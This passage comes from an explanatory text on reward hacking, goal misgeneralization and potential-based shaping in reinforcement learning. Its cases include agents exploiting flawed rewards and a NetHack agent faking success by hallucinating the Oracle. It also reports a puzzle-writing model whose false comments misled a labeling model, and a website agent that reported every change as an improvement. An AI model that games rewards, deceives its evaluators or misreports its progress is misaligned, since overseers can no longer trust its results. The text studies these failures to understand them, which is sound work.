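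The explanation for the ladder is doubtful, because the judge was probably not a person. Ibarz and colleagues took each frozen model from the best of several runs, and they had several runs only with an automatic judge. That judge chose clips by the points earned in them, regardless of the agent's prospects. Standing on the top rung earns no points, so the judge would not favor a clip of that over any other clip without points.

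Ibarz and colleagues give a different reason, which is that the reward model was imprecise about timing. Comparing clips gives information only about each clip's total reward. Suppose every clip in which the agent gets the key also shows it on the top rung for 10 steps. A model could fit the judge's choices by giving 100 for the key or by giving 10 for each step on the rung. Under the second model, an agent that stands on the rung for 1,000 steps earns 10,000. The reward ends up on a state just before the goal where the agent can wait, as it would if the judge had been thinking about the agent's prospects.

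This kind of error is fairly easy to correct if the judging continues. Once the agent spends much of its time on the rung, the comparisons include clips of it standing there, and judges prefer clips in which it scores points. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model.

### When people judged the clips

In some experiments, Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors to compare the clips and told them to judge only the outcomes they could see. Compared with agents trained with the automatic judge, agents trained on the contractors' judgements did better only in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

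The contractors' choices show that they were thinking ahead anyway. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. They presumably meant to encourage exploration, but their choices created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behavior. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball drop and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they gave lower ratings to clips in which the explorer died, although dying loses no points in the game, and the agent became passive.

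Thinking ahead explains only part of the gap. The contractors also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their comparisons, which did little harm in most games but hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

These cases fit Theorem 2 better than the ladder does, because a person was rewarding the means to an end. They also happened while the contractors were still judging new clips. More comparisons can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts the judge's preferences, but if the judge keeps preferring hits to points, more comparisons will reinforce that mistake.

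### A language model reads the messages

NetHack is far more varied than Pong, so a reward model for it needs many more comparisons. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used 500,000 pairs, which would take a person about 670 hours at 750 an hour. They gave the job to Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Their method, also called Motif, has four steps:

1. Agents trained on the game score play NetHack, and the researchers save what appears on the screen. On 10% to 20% of screens the game prints a short message, such as "The door opens."
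2. Llama 2 reads two of these messages, writes down what it knows about NetHack, compares them and chooses the one that suggests better play. It can also choose neither.
3. A small network learns a reward for each message from these choices, using the same formula as before with single messages in place of clips.
4. A new agent plays NetHack and receives this reward, either alone or added to the task reward.

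Llama 2 never plays the game or sees the map, so it needs only general knowledge of NetHack, which some models lack. The researchers also asked FLAN-T5 XXL, an older model, about NetHack, and it described the game as a first-person shooter. Llama 2 correctly described the goal of the game but still made mistakes. In one published answer, it chose a message about a staircase up, giving as one reason that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. The learned reward also had some bias toward longer messages.

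To discourage repetition, the researchers divided each reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current game, so the agent earns an eighth of the first reward for the second appearance and a twenty-seventh for the third. However often a message appears in one game, the agent's total reward for it never exceeds about 1.2 times the first. The researchers also set the reward to zero for the lower-rated half of messages. When they removed the division, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to interact with armor and weapons that its set of actions didn't allow it to use.

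The agent trained on these rewards alone got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards raised the score further. The agent trained on the score hurried down the stairs, where it met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on Llama 2's judgements stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. It killed its own pet in about 33% of games, compared with 99% for the agent trained on the score, which gained points by doing so.

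Llama 2's instructions included a sentence telling it to prefer agents that maximize the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. Without that sentence, the agent still did well but scored significantly lower.

Many of the highest-rated messages are about opening doors and finding hidden passages, which earn no points themselves but often lead to something that does. Klissarov and colleagues write that this makes their reward resemble a value function, as Theorem 2 would suggest. They see this as a strength, because the agent gets credit for a useful step immediately instead of having to discover its value much later. Rewarding intermediate steps can trap an agent at one of them, but it also seems to be a large part of why the method works. Dividing by the cube probably prevented much of the harm, since the agent couldn't earn much by opening doors over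 and over.

Changing the instructions given to Llama 2, the judge, changed how agents behaved. An instruction to prefer gold more than doubled the gold an agent collected, and one to prefer combat raised kills by 150%. An instruction to prefer going down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%. Llama 2 applied the combat instruction literally, and its reward began to favor attacking the pet.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

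Klissarov and colleagues also tried Motif on a much harder task: finding the Oracle, a character who lives between levels 5 and 9 of the dungeon. The agent receives a reward of 50 for standing next to the Oracle. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without learning from human games.

According to D'Oro's post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, agents trained on only the task reward or only Llama 2's judgements never found the Oracle. An agent trained on the sum of the two succeeded about 30% of the time, though Dharna and colleagues report 40%.

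The successful agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, then killed and ate it. A hallucinating hero sees every monster as a randomly chosen creature, so the agent went up to a monster and, without attacking, waited until it looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success then recorded the task as complete.

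The researchers first thought that the agent had to survive next to a hostile monster while it waited. In the comments on *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a NetHack player doubted this. The game has about 385 kinds of monster, so the agent would need to spend around 137 turns beside one to have a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginning character would be unlikely to survive that long. One of the paper's two lead authors checked again and found that the agent was pressing Enter, which changes the hallucinated creature without any time passing in the game, so the monster never gets to attack.

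Another commenter asked whether the language model had suggested the trick. A reader who had talked to the author replied that Llama 2 had only supplied the judgements behind the reward, and that the agent had found the trick by trial and error.

### Two different faults

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, because agents behaved acceptably when they maximized each reward alone but cheated when they maximized the sum. The name is accurate, but it makes the task reward sound better than it was, since that reward was harmless on its own only because the agent never learned anything from it.

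The first fault was in the success check, which looked for the Oracle's symbol next to the hero's on the screen. The screen shows what the hero perceives, which may not be what is there. The agent therefore got the same task reward for hallucinating the Oracle next to it as for reaching the real one. An agent that explored well enough could have found this trick without help from Llama 2. The fake crafting tables in Minecraft relied on the same kind of fault.

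The second fault appears only when the rewards are combined. The learned reward taught the agent to fight and stay alive, skills that let it exploit the faulty check. It may also have encouraged the trick, since two of its highest-rated messages are prompts about eating a corpse, but the researchers did not test this.

On the ladder, the game's own reward was sound, but the agent got stuck on a learned substitute for it. In the Oracle task, the task reward itself was wrong, and the agent pursued it after using the learned reward to become competent. A better judge of progress would not have fixed the task reward and might have made the cheating more common. Agents found the Oracle much more consistently when the judge was the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, than when it was one of the two smaller versions. With the largest judge and the standard instructions, agents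 usually "found" the Oracle by hallucinating it.

The researchers corrected the check so that it no longer counted success during a hallucination. This lowered the measured success rate of the agent trained on both rewards, but the agent could still complete the task. Llama 2's judgements had therefore given it some real ability to find the Oracle.

In a separate experiment, they left the faulty check in place and reworded the instructions to Llama 2, keeping almost the same meaning. The new version called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for comments on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement toward the goal. The agent trained on these judgements learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

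The new wording did not solve the problem, because the trick was still available and would still have earned the full reward. The wording changed Llama 2's choices, which changed the learned reward and therefore what the agent happened to learn first. On the task of maximizing the score, the same change made no significant difference, so a designer who tested it only there would not have seen that wording could change the agent's behavior. D'Oro concludes that, with current methods, engineers may hardly be able to predict whether such a system will behave as intended.

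### Judging during play

Motif's reward model, like the ones that failed in Ibarz and colleagues' test, is frozen before the agent starts to play, so Llama 2 never judges the new agent's behavior. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) instead has a language model judge messages while the agent is learning. This method matched Motif's performance on NetHack tasks with rare rewards. In principle, continued judging can also correct the reward model when an agent starts to exploit it. But it would not have caught the hallucinating agent unless the judge could also overrule the task's success check.

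A language model can also write the reward as a program, as in the grid world where an agent learned to walk in circles because of one such bonus. To write the program, the model needs the game's source code or a detailed description of it, while judging messages requires only the messages.

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) divides the judging into smaller questions. A person describes several skills in ordinary language, and a language model's preferences provide a separate reward for each one. The language model then writes code that selects which skill to use at each point. Each judgement is easier because the model doesn't have to weigh gold against safety or depth. But the agent can still learn a skill badly if the model misinterprets its description, and the code has to switch skills at the right time.

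A system can also mislead the model judging its behavior if it writes part of what that model reads. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from outside games. To collect programming puzzles for every combination of skills, they had one language model write puzzles and another label the skills each puzzle required. In one test, the first model began adding comments that falsely described its simple programs as needing advanced skills, and the second model copied those descriptions into its labels. The collection filled up with puzzles that only looked varied and difficult. The researchers solved the problem by removing the comments before giving the code to the second model.

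## Can an agent given the right goal still follow the measure?

In most of the cases so far, the fault lay in the reward or evaluation, which favored what the agent did. But a correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue the real goal. If following a progress measure always achieves the goal during training, an agent that follows the measure earns the same reward as one that pursues the goal. The designer may notice the difference only when the agent meets a situation where following the measure no longer achieves the goal.

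### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such a situation in the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level. Nothing else is rewarded, so the reward matches the real goal. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent can't memorize a route, but the researchers put the coin at the far right of every training level, next to a wall.

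After training, the agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because the agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

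Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with randomly placed coins. Randomizing 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomizing more reduced it further. At 2%, the randomized levels add only a small incentive to seek the coin. An agent that always runs right gets every coin in the other 98% of levels, so if it missed half the coins in the remaining 2%, it would lose only 1% of the available reward.

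In a second game, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

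### Collecting keys instead of opening chests

In Keys and Chests, the agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest takes one key, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used to open a chest.

The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. But the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward and so lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

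Keys are a means to an end, like the instrumental goal in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example. The designer in that example rewarded the means by mistake, but here only the end was rewarded. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys partly because it had chances to collect them more often than it received rewards for chests.

### What the agent's own value estimate had learned

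The learning algorithm in these experiments trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates the value of each state, and the algorithm uses these estimates to improve the actor. The critic is therefore a progress measure that the agent learns for itself, in this case from a correct reward.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 CoinRun images, taken at different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

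The researchers then let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, where the coin had been during training. The actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, whereas an actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped in front of it. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. A designer could therefore correct the critic's estimates and still have an agent that runs past the coin.

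### Does training favor goals that are cheap to compute?

The coin's position explains why the agent could learn the wrong goal without losing reward, but not why it did. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) argues that training tends to favor goals that are easy to compute and check. This argument predates the CoinRun experiments, which support some of its premises better than others.

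It assumes that the trained network itself searches for actions that serve some internal goal. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their CoinRun results don't show this happening. A network could learn to press right and jump at obstacles without representing any destination.

The argument also assumes that training selects behavior and cannot select the goal behind it. Suppose an agent earns reward for light, and the only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button that always lights it ten seconds later. An agent that wants light and one that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. CoinRun fits this premise by design, since running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every training level. The 2% result fits too, because the agents did much better once the two earned different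 rewards in some levels.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that an agent that pursued only the real goal would have to work out, again and again, which nearby things contribute to it. Training can do this work in advance by giving the agent a simpler goal, which leaves more computation for planning. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a dislike of pain instead of a wish to spread their genes. A child who had only that wish would need to realize that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain is also easy to check because the child feels it directly, while early humans could not observe their genes.

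CoinRun is a weak test of this claim. The coin is visible on the screen and finding it takes little planning, so the real goal was also easy to pursue. Moving right may be even easier, but nobody measured the difference. The claim should matter more in a game like NetHack, where Ascension is tens of thousands of turns away and the number of monsters killed is available immediately.

Hubinger and colleagues add that training tends to prefer simple solutions, and that some wrong goals are probably simpler than the right one, because many goals fit the training data but only one is correct everywhere. "Move right" is simple, but it is less clear that the critic's wall is simpler than a coin. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Perhaps color is simpler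 than shape for such a network, but we could have given a similar explanation if it had chosen the line.

The last premise is about the order in which an agent learns. To use a measure to pursue the real goal, an agent must know how its actions affect the measure and how the measure affects the goal. Only the first kind of knowledge is useful by itself. Training that improves a network in small steps should therefore make it good at pursuing measures first and perhaps align it with the goal later. The CoinRun results describe agents after training, so they don't show whether an agent that ran right would have learned to seek coins with more training.

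A simpler explanation is that the training levels gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin, so any built-in leaning toward position over appearance would have been enough to make it pursue the position. Langosco and colleagues accept that the failure is unavoidable in such levels unless the learner's leanings happen to match what the designer wants. This explanation seems sufficient for CoinRun. It fits less well when the cheese moved around near the corner, because the agents kept using location even though the training data distinguished it from the cheese. A stricter test of Hubinger and colleagues' argument would make the real goal hard to compute and the measure slightly less rewarding, then vary both to see when training switches from one to the other.

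An agent may also keep pursuing the wrong goal when it can observe evidence against it. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that used the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert, even though it could observe the negative rewards it received. It had probably never needed to check the expert's order, because the expert was always right during training.

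### When a language model has the goal in writing

A designer can remove some of this ambiguity by telling a language model the goal in words, but examples can still mislead it. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknowns whose values it had to ask for. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, it asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. Training on a bad measure can also have lasting effects. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found that models trained on faulty coding tests could still reason about exploiting them after a correct reward had suppressed the cheating.

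Even a model that understands its instructions perfectly has to judge whether it is getting closer to the goal. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this judgment by asking a language-model agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator calculated signups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The agent could not access the simulator.

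In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator decided whether to keep it. One evaluator relied on the agent's own report. Another was a stronger language model that read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. It was instructed to demand evidence and reject by default. The third kept a change only if simulated signups rose. Each evaluator handled three runs of six cycles. The sites started with an average of 33.3 signups. The signup figures below are also averages over the three runs.

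| Evaluator | Changes kept, out of 18 | Kept changes that lowered signups | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The signup count | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In all 54 cycles, the agent said its change was an improvement, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. In one run, its first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise, an email box and a named testimonial, and signups fell to 91. All six changes sounded sensible, and the agent reported each one as an improvement.

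The stronger model was more selective, but it also rejected three of the eight changes that raised signups. Park and Choi attribute its errors to the information available to it. They gave the same evaluators another task with five requirements that anyone could check by reading the files, such as having an email field and exactly three steps. The stronger model made no mistakes on this task, but half the changes kept because of the agent's own report still achieved nothing.

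The zero in the table's last row is true by definition, since that evaluator kept only changes that raised signups. The experiment was also small, used only one agent model, and ran on a simulator whose formula the researchers wrote. Park and Choi cite reports that about two-thirds of ideas that experts find plausible fail in real online experiments, so the agent's guesses may have been no worse than people's. Its reports were the bigger problem, because they were equally positive whether a change had helped or not.

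The signup count was also an imperfect goal. In one cycle, the agent removed the email verification step. The stronger model flagged that this would only produce more unverified signups, but the simulator counted the change as an improvement.

Park and Choi began the study after watching an agent run a real website for six weeks. The agent judged its own cycles by whether they had produced a new analysis, and it accepted all 57 that it evaluated. Meanwhile, visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the lack of growth, but describing it counted as another new analysis. This was a single case with no comparison, and the criterion was poor, so it shows less about the agent's judgement than the experiment does.

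### False sub-goals in Pokémon

A long game gives a player more feedback than that website did, but the player still has to interpret the feedback. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes an early version of Anthropic's Claude playing Pokémon Red, the same game Whidden's agent played. After reappearing at a Pokémon Center near the Mt. Moon cave, Claude wrongly believed it had gotten through the cave.

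According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours on the sub-goal of finding tea, an item that exists in a later remake of the game but not in the version it was playing. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) explains how such a mistake could last. To save space, the model kept a list of its goals and updated it as it played. Once a false goal was on the list, the model treated it as fact and became "fixated on achieving impossible or irrelevant goals".

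The list was also useful. Gemini finished the game, and *Gemini 2.5* credits the model's ability to follow a goal for as long as necessary, through real and imagined setbacks. A player that dropped every sub-goal after an hour without success would not search forever for tea, but it would also give up on items that exist.

Later Claude models had trouble with this balance too. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 searched an office building for a key card it needed. The card was lying on the ground, but the model treated items on the ground as worthless. It searched the building's floors repeatedly for weeks, taking over 50,000 steps, when the whole game up to then had taken 29,000. It also tended to see things that weren't there when it was close to where it expected a goal to be.

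Its successor, Opus 4.6, was stuck for months on puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches. The post attributes this to poor vision. A viewer replied that the model could often see the switches but dismissed them as decoration, which would make the problem one of reasoning.

Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. The post reports that it had less tunnel vision, and that it and probably 4.6 noticed sooner than 4.5 when an approach was failing. But 4.7 sometimes gave up too quickly. It left one dark tunnel to get a move that lights up the tunnel, although the software connecting the model to the game already marked where it could walk. It also went back and forth between dungeons that it could have finished one at a time. These comparisons are informal, and the software changed between models. The newest model could press more buttons per step, and it had happened to throw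 away an item that had let earlier models escape from caves and lose their progress.

Having a second model watch for such mistakes helps only partly. In *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red*, the experimenter had another model advise the player when it seemed stuck. The advice sometimes got the player out of a loop, but occasionally the adviser accepted a false belief from the player's notes. Like Park and Choi's stronger model, it was judging progress from what the player had written.

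Early beliefs also persist in settings other than Pokémon. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, found that agents often settled on an early assumption or habit and then explored only a narrow range of familiar actions. It identifies this as one of two root causes of failure, the other being a lack of ability.

The newest models get through long games much faster. In September 2026, the month it won NetHack, GPT-6 Astra also completed the puzzle game Portal by itself in 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Any false sub-goals it adopted evidently didn't stop it from finishing, but the result doesn't show how much time it lost to them. Portal also makes it obvious when a player has solved a room. Park and Choi's agent had no such signal, and its mistakes came from changes that looked like progress.

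## Can a progress bonus be added without changing the best strategy?

A designer can add a bonus for progress without making a correct reward wrong, though even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the right goal. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent rode its bicycle in circles because it earned a bonus for approaching the goal and lost nothing for riding away. Ng and colleagues' method, called potential-based shaping, sets the penalty for losing progress so that the bonus never changes which policy is best.

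The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives this bonus on top of the task reward:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's own discount factor. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

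The bonus for reaching s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and the bonus for leaving s₁ subtracts the same amount. The potentials of all later states cancel in the same way, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks toward zero, so the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) over an endless game.

The agent can't change where it started, so this total is the same whatever it does. The bonus shifts the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount. This leaves the policies' ranking and the gaps between them unchanged, so a policy that was 2 points short of the best is still 2 points short.

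Suppose an agent can walk around a loop of three rooms, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 10 and 20, and γ is 0.9. One lap from A earns:

| Move | Bonus | Discounted to the start of the lap |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 7.2 |
| C to A | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −16.2 |
| Whole lap | | 0 |

A lap that starts in B gives the agent a return of −2.71, and so does waiting in B for three steps at −1 each, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

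The γ in the formula is necessary. If the bonus were Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent would earn 10 twice and then lose 20. Because the loss comes last, discounting reduces it the most, and each lap would yield a net gain of 10 + 9 − 16.2 = 2.8. The bonuses and the penalty would cancel only if the agent didn't discount.

### Repairing the bicycle and the soccer player

A simplified bicycle moves along a row of squares. Each step earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward, a step forward and a step back together earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent can earn unlimited reward by repeating them. The designer can fix this by giving each square a potential 3 higher than the one before it and setting the bonus equal to the change in potential. The step back then has a bonus of −3, and the two steps together earn −2, as they would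 without any bonus.

For the real bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in meters. Without discounting, the bonuses from the two halves of each lap would then cancel.

For the soccer player that vibrated against the ball, the potential could be 1 while the player touches the ball and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, reaching the ball gives a bonus of 0.99, and leaving it on the next step gives −1, which is discounted to −0.99. The two cancel, so touching the ball repeatedly earns nothing. Staying in contact gives −0.01 per step, so the player has no reason to linger either. The bonus still encourages the first approach to the ball, as the designer intended.

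### Is this the only safe form?

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary if a bonus must preserve the best policy in every game. A designer can always multiply all rewards by a positive number, but beyond that, any bonus that is not a difference in potential will change the best policy in some game. For example, if a bonus gives a net gain in reward around some loop, we can invent a game in which the only alternative to the loop is a goal worth slightly less than that gain, so the agent does best by taking the loop.

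Other kinds of bonus can still be harmless in some games. The reward for eating pellets in Zhai and colleagues' Pac-Man was never taken back, and the agent still learned to win. A designer who knows how a particular game works can use such bonuses safely. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of a bonus whose average is the same for every action in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes, for any given task, all the changes to the reward that leave the best policies unchanged. With a potential, the designer can be sure the bonus is safe without knowing how the game works.

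### Why the ideal potential is the value

Any bounded potential leaves the best policy of an endless game unchanged, but some potentials help the agent much more than others. Ng and colleagues suggested using the best estimate of V\*, the value of each state under the best policy. If the estimate is exact, every best action brings a total reward of 0 on average and every other action brings less, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead.

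The hero at the fork, from the first section, can take a coin worth 1 or walk into a passage that leads to a chest worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the fork has a value of 9 and the passage a value of 10. If these are the potentials, and the potential is 0 once the game is over, his moves earn:

| Move | Task reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | 1 | 0 − 9 = −9 | −8 |
| Enter the passage | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
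| Wait in the passage | 0 | 9 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| Open the chest | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

If the designer instead uses the same values as rewards, the hero receives 10 for every step he spends in the passage. Waiting there forever is worth 100, so he never opens the chest. Marklund and colleagues analyzed this mistake. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of walking robots, makes the same distinction between direct shaping, which rewards the current level of Φ, and potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in it.

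The totals in the table measure how far each move falls short of the best one, as did the rewards in Bradley Knox's experiments. Approximation does less harm in a potential than it did in those rewards, because the task reward remains and all of Φ, including any errors, cancels out.

In practice, a rough estimate of value may be enough to speed up learning. Ng and colleagues tested a grid in which the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. For a trip of about t steps, with n of the five stages completed, their simplest potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. If the trip takes 50 steps and the agent has collected two flags, this gives −25. The formula assumes that all stages are equally long and that the agent is always halfway through one. Agents with such potentials learned the route faster than agents without them.

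### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that this kind of bonus has the same effect as changing what the agent expects before it starts to learn. His proof covers agents that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. One agent receives the bonus, and another instead starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values for state s. If both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections to their Q-values.

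Suppose two agents each move from a state with potential 4 to one with potential 10 and receive no task reward, with γ = 0.9. The first agent gets the bonus, and its estimates start at 0. It receives 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so its estimate was 5 too low. The second agent gets no bonus, but its estimates start at each state's potential. Its estimate was 4 and should now be 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it was also 5 too low. The errors match at every later step too, so the two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Nearly all common methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so the agents also behave alike.

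This explains why the bonus can guide an agent early on without trapping it. A first guess affects what the agent tries, but experience gradually replaces that guess. Wiewiora concludes that anyone using a table can skip the bonus and fill in the guesses directly. The initial guesses of a neural network are harder to set, so the bonus is still useful there. The equivalence fails if the potential changes during training.

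### What happens when the game ends

Most games end, and no later step cancels the potential of the final state. After N steps, the bonuses add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the agent can influence the first term by choosing which state the game ends in.

Grześ gives an example in which an agent in a state with potential 0 can reach either of two endings in one step. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second has no task reward but, because of a bad guess, has a potential of 1,000. With the bonus and a discount factor of γ, the first ending is worth 100 + 10γ and the second is worth 1,000γ. The agent will choose the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and almost all discount factors in use are higher than that.

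The solution is to set the potential to zero whenever a game ends, whether in a win, a loss or a timeout. The final step then cancels whatever the agent has gained from the potential. A state in which one game timed out can keep its usual potential in games that continue past it. Leaving out the bonus on the final step doesn't work, because the potentials of the states just before the endings can mislead the agent in the same way.

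The same rule matters when several agents learn together. Potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of a game, the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In one of Grześ's examples, two players can settle for a reward of 9, or try to coordinate and get 10 if they succeed and −10 if they fail. Neither player would normally stick with a plan that leads to −10. But if that ending has a large enough potential and the bonus for reaching it is never subtracted, a plan that leads there becomes an equilibrium.

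### Taking back rewards for novelty

The original theorem doesn't cover most novelty rewards, because they depend on what the agent has seen before as well as on its current state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to them. Its method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, gives the novelty reward as usual and subtracts all of it on the last step of the game. If an agent receives 3 and then 2 for novelty and the game ends on the third step, with γ = 0.9, the method subtracts 3/0.81 + 2/0.9, or about 5.9, on that step. Discounted by two steps, this is 4.8, which equals the discounted total of the two rewards, 3 + 0.9 × 2.

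The proof requires that the reward at each step not depend on what the agent does later. Most novelty rewards meet this condition, but rewards for empowerment (how much the agent can influence what happens next) generally do not.

Because the novelty reward is deducted only at the end of the game, the agent can pursue it for a long time before learning that it gains nothing overall. This helps the agent explore, but it may also learn to rate the last part of a game as bad, though the goal is often there. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a second version that first subtracts the average novelty reward, so that the final deduction is about zero on average.

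Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, then generalized the method to let the designer choose when to take each reward back. They call this generalized reward matching, because it matches each reward with a later charge. They tested it in a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. The novelty reward was a fixed weight divided by the number of visits to the current state in that game. The table shows how long training took and how many steps the agent then needed per game, out of a maximum of 640:

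| Novelty reward | Training steps, weight 0.005 and γ = 0.99 | Steps per game | Training steps, weight 0.025 and γ = 0.995 | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Did not learn | 634.8 |
| Never taken back | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Did not learn | 634.7 |
| Average subtracted, rest taken back at the end | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
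| Taken back after 10 steps | 1.01 million | 37.4 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |

With the larger weight, an agent that kept its novelty rewards had a reason to delay reaching the goal. At γ = 0.995, arriving one step later reduces the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005. An agent that has visited its square once can earn 0.025/2 = 0.0125 by staying for another step, and it gains from each extra step up to the fourth visit. With the smaller weight, an extra step reduces the discounted goal reward by up to 0.01 and earns at most 0.0025, so the agent had little reason to wait.

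Taking rewards back after 10 steps worked well in both settings. But two other agents with the same theoretical guarantee did worse at the larger weight. One never learned the task, and the other took about 14 steps more than necessary. All three had the same best policy and differed only in how close training brought them to it.

In a second test, an agent had to walk 13 steps along a cliff to reach a goal. Agents could easily learn this without novelty rewards. In the first paper, agents with random network distillation never reached the goal, while agents whose novelty rewards had the average subtracted and the rest taken back did as well as agents without novelty rewards. In the later paper, agents with plain random network distillation caught up, but took about 4,000 games, compared with 500 for agents without it. How much novelty rewards distract an agent therefore seems to depend a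 good deal on the details of the experiment.

### Treating knowledge as progress

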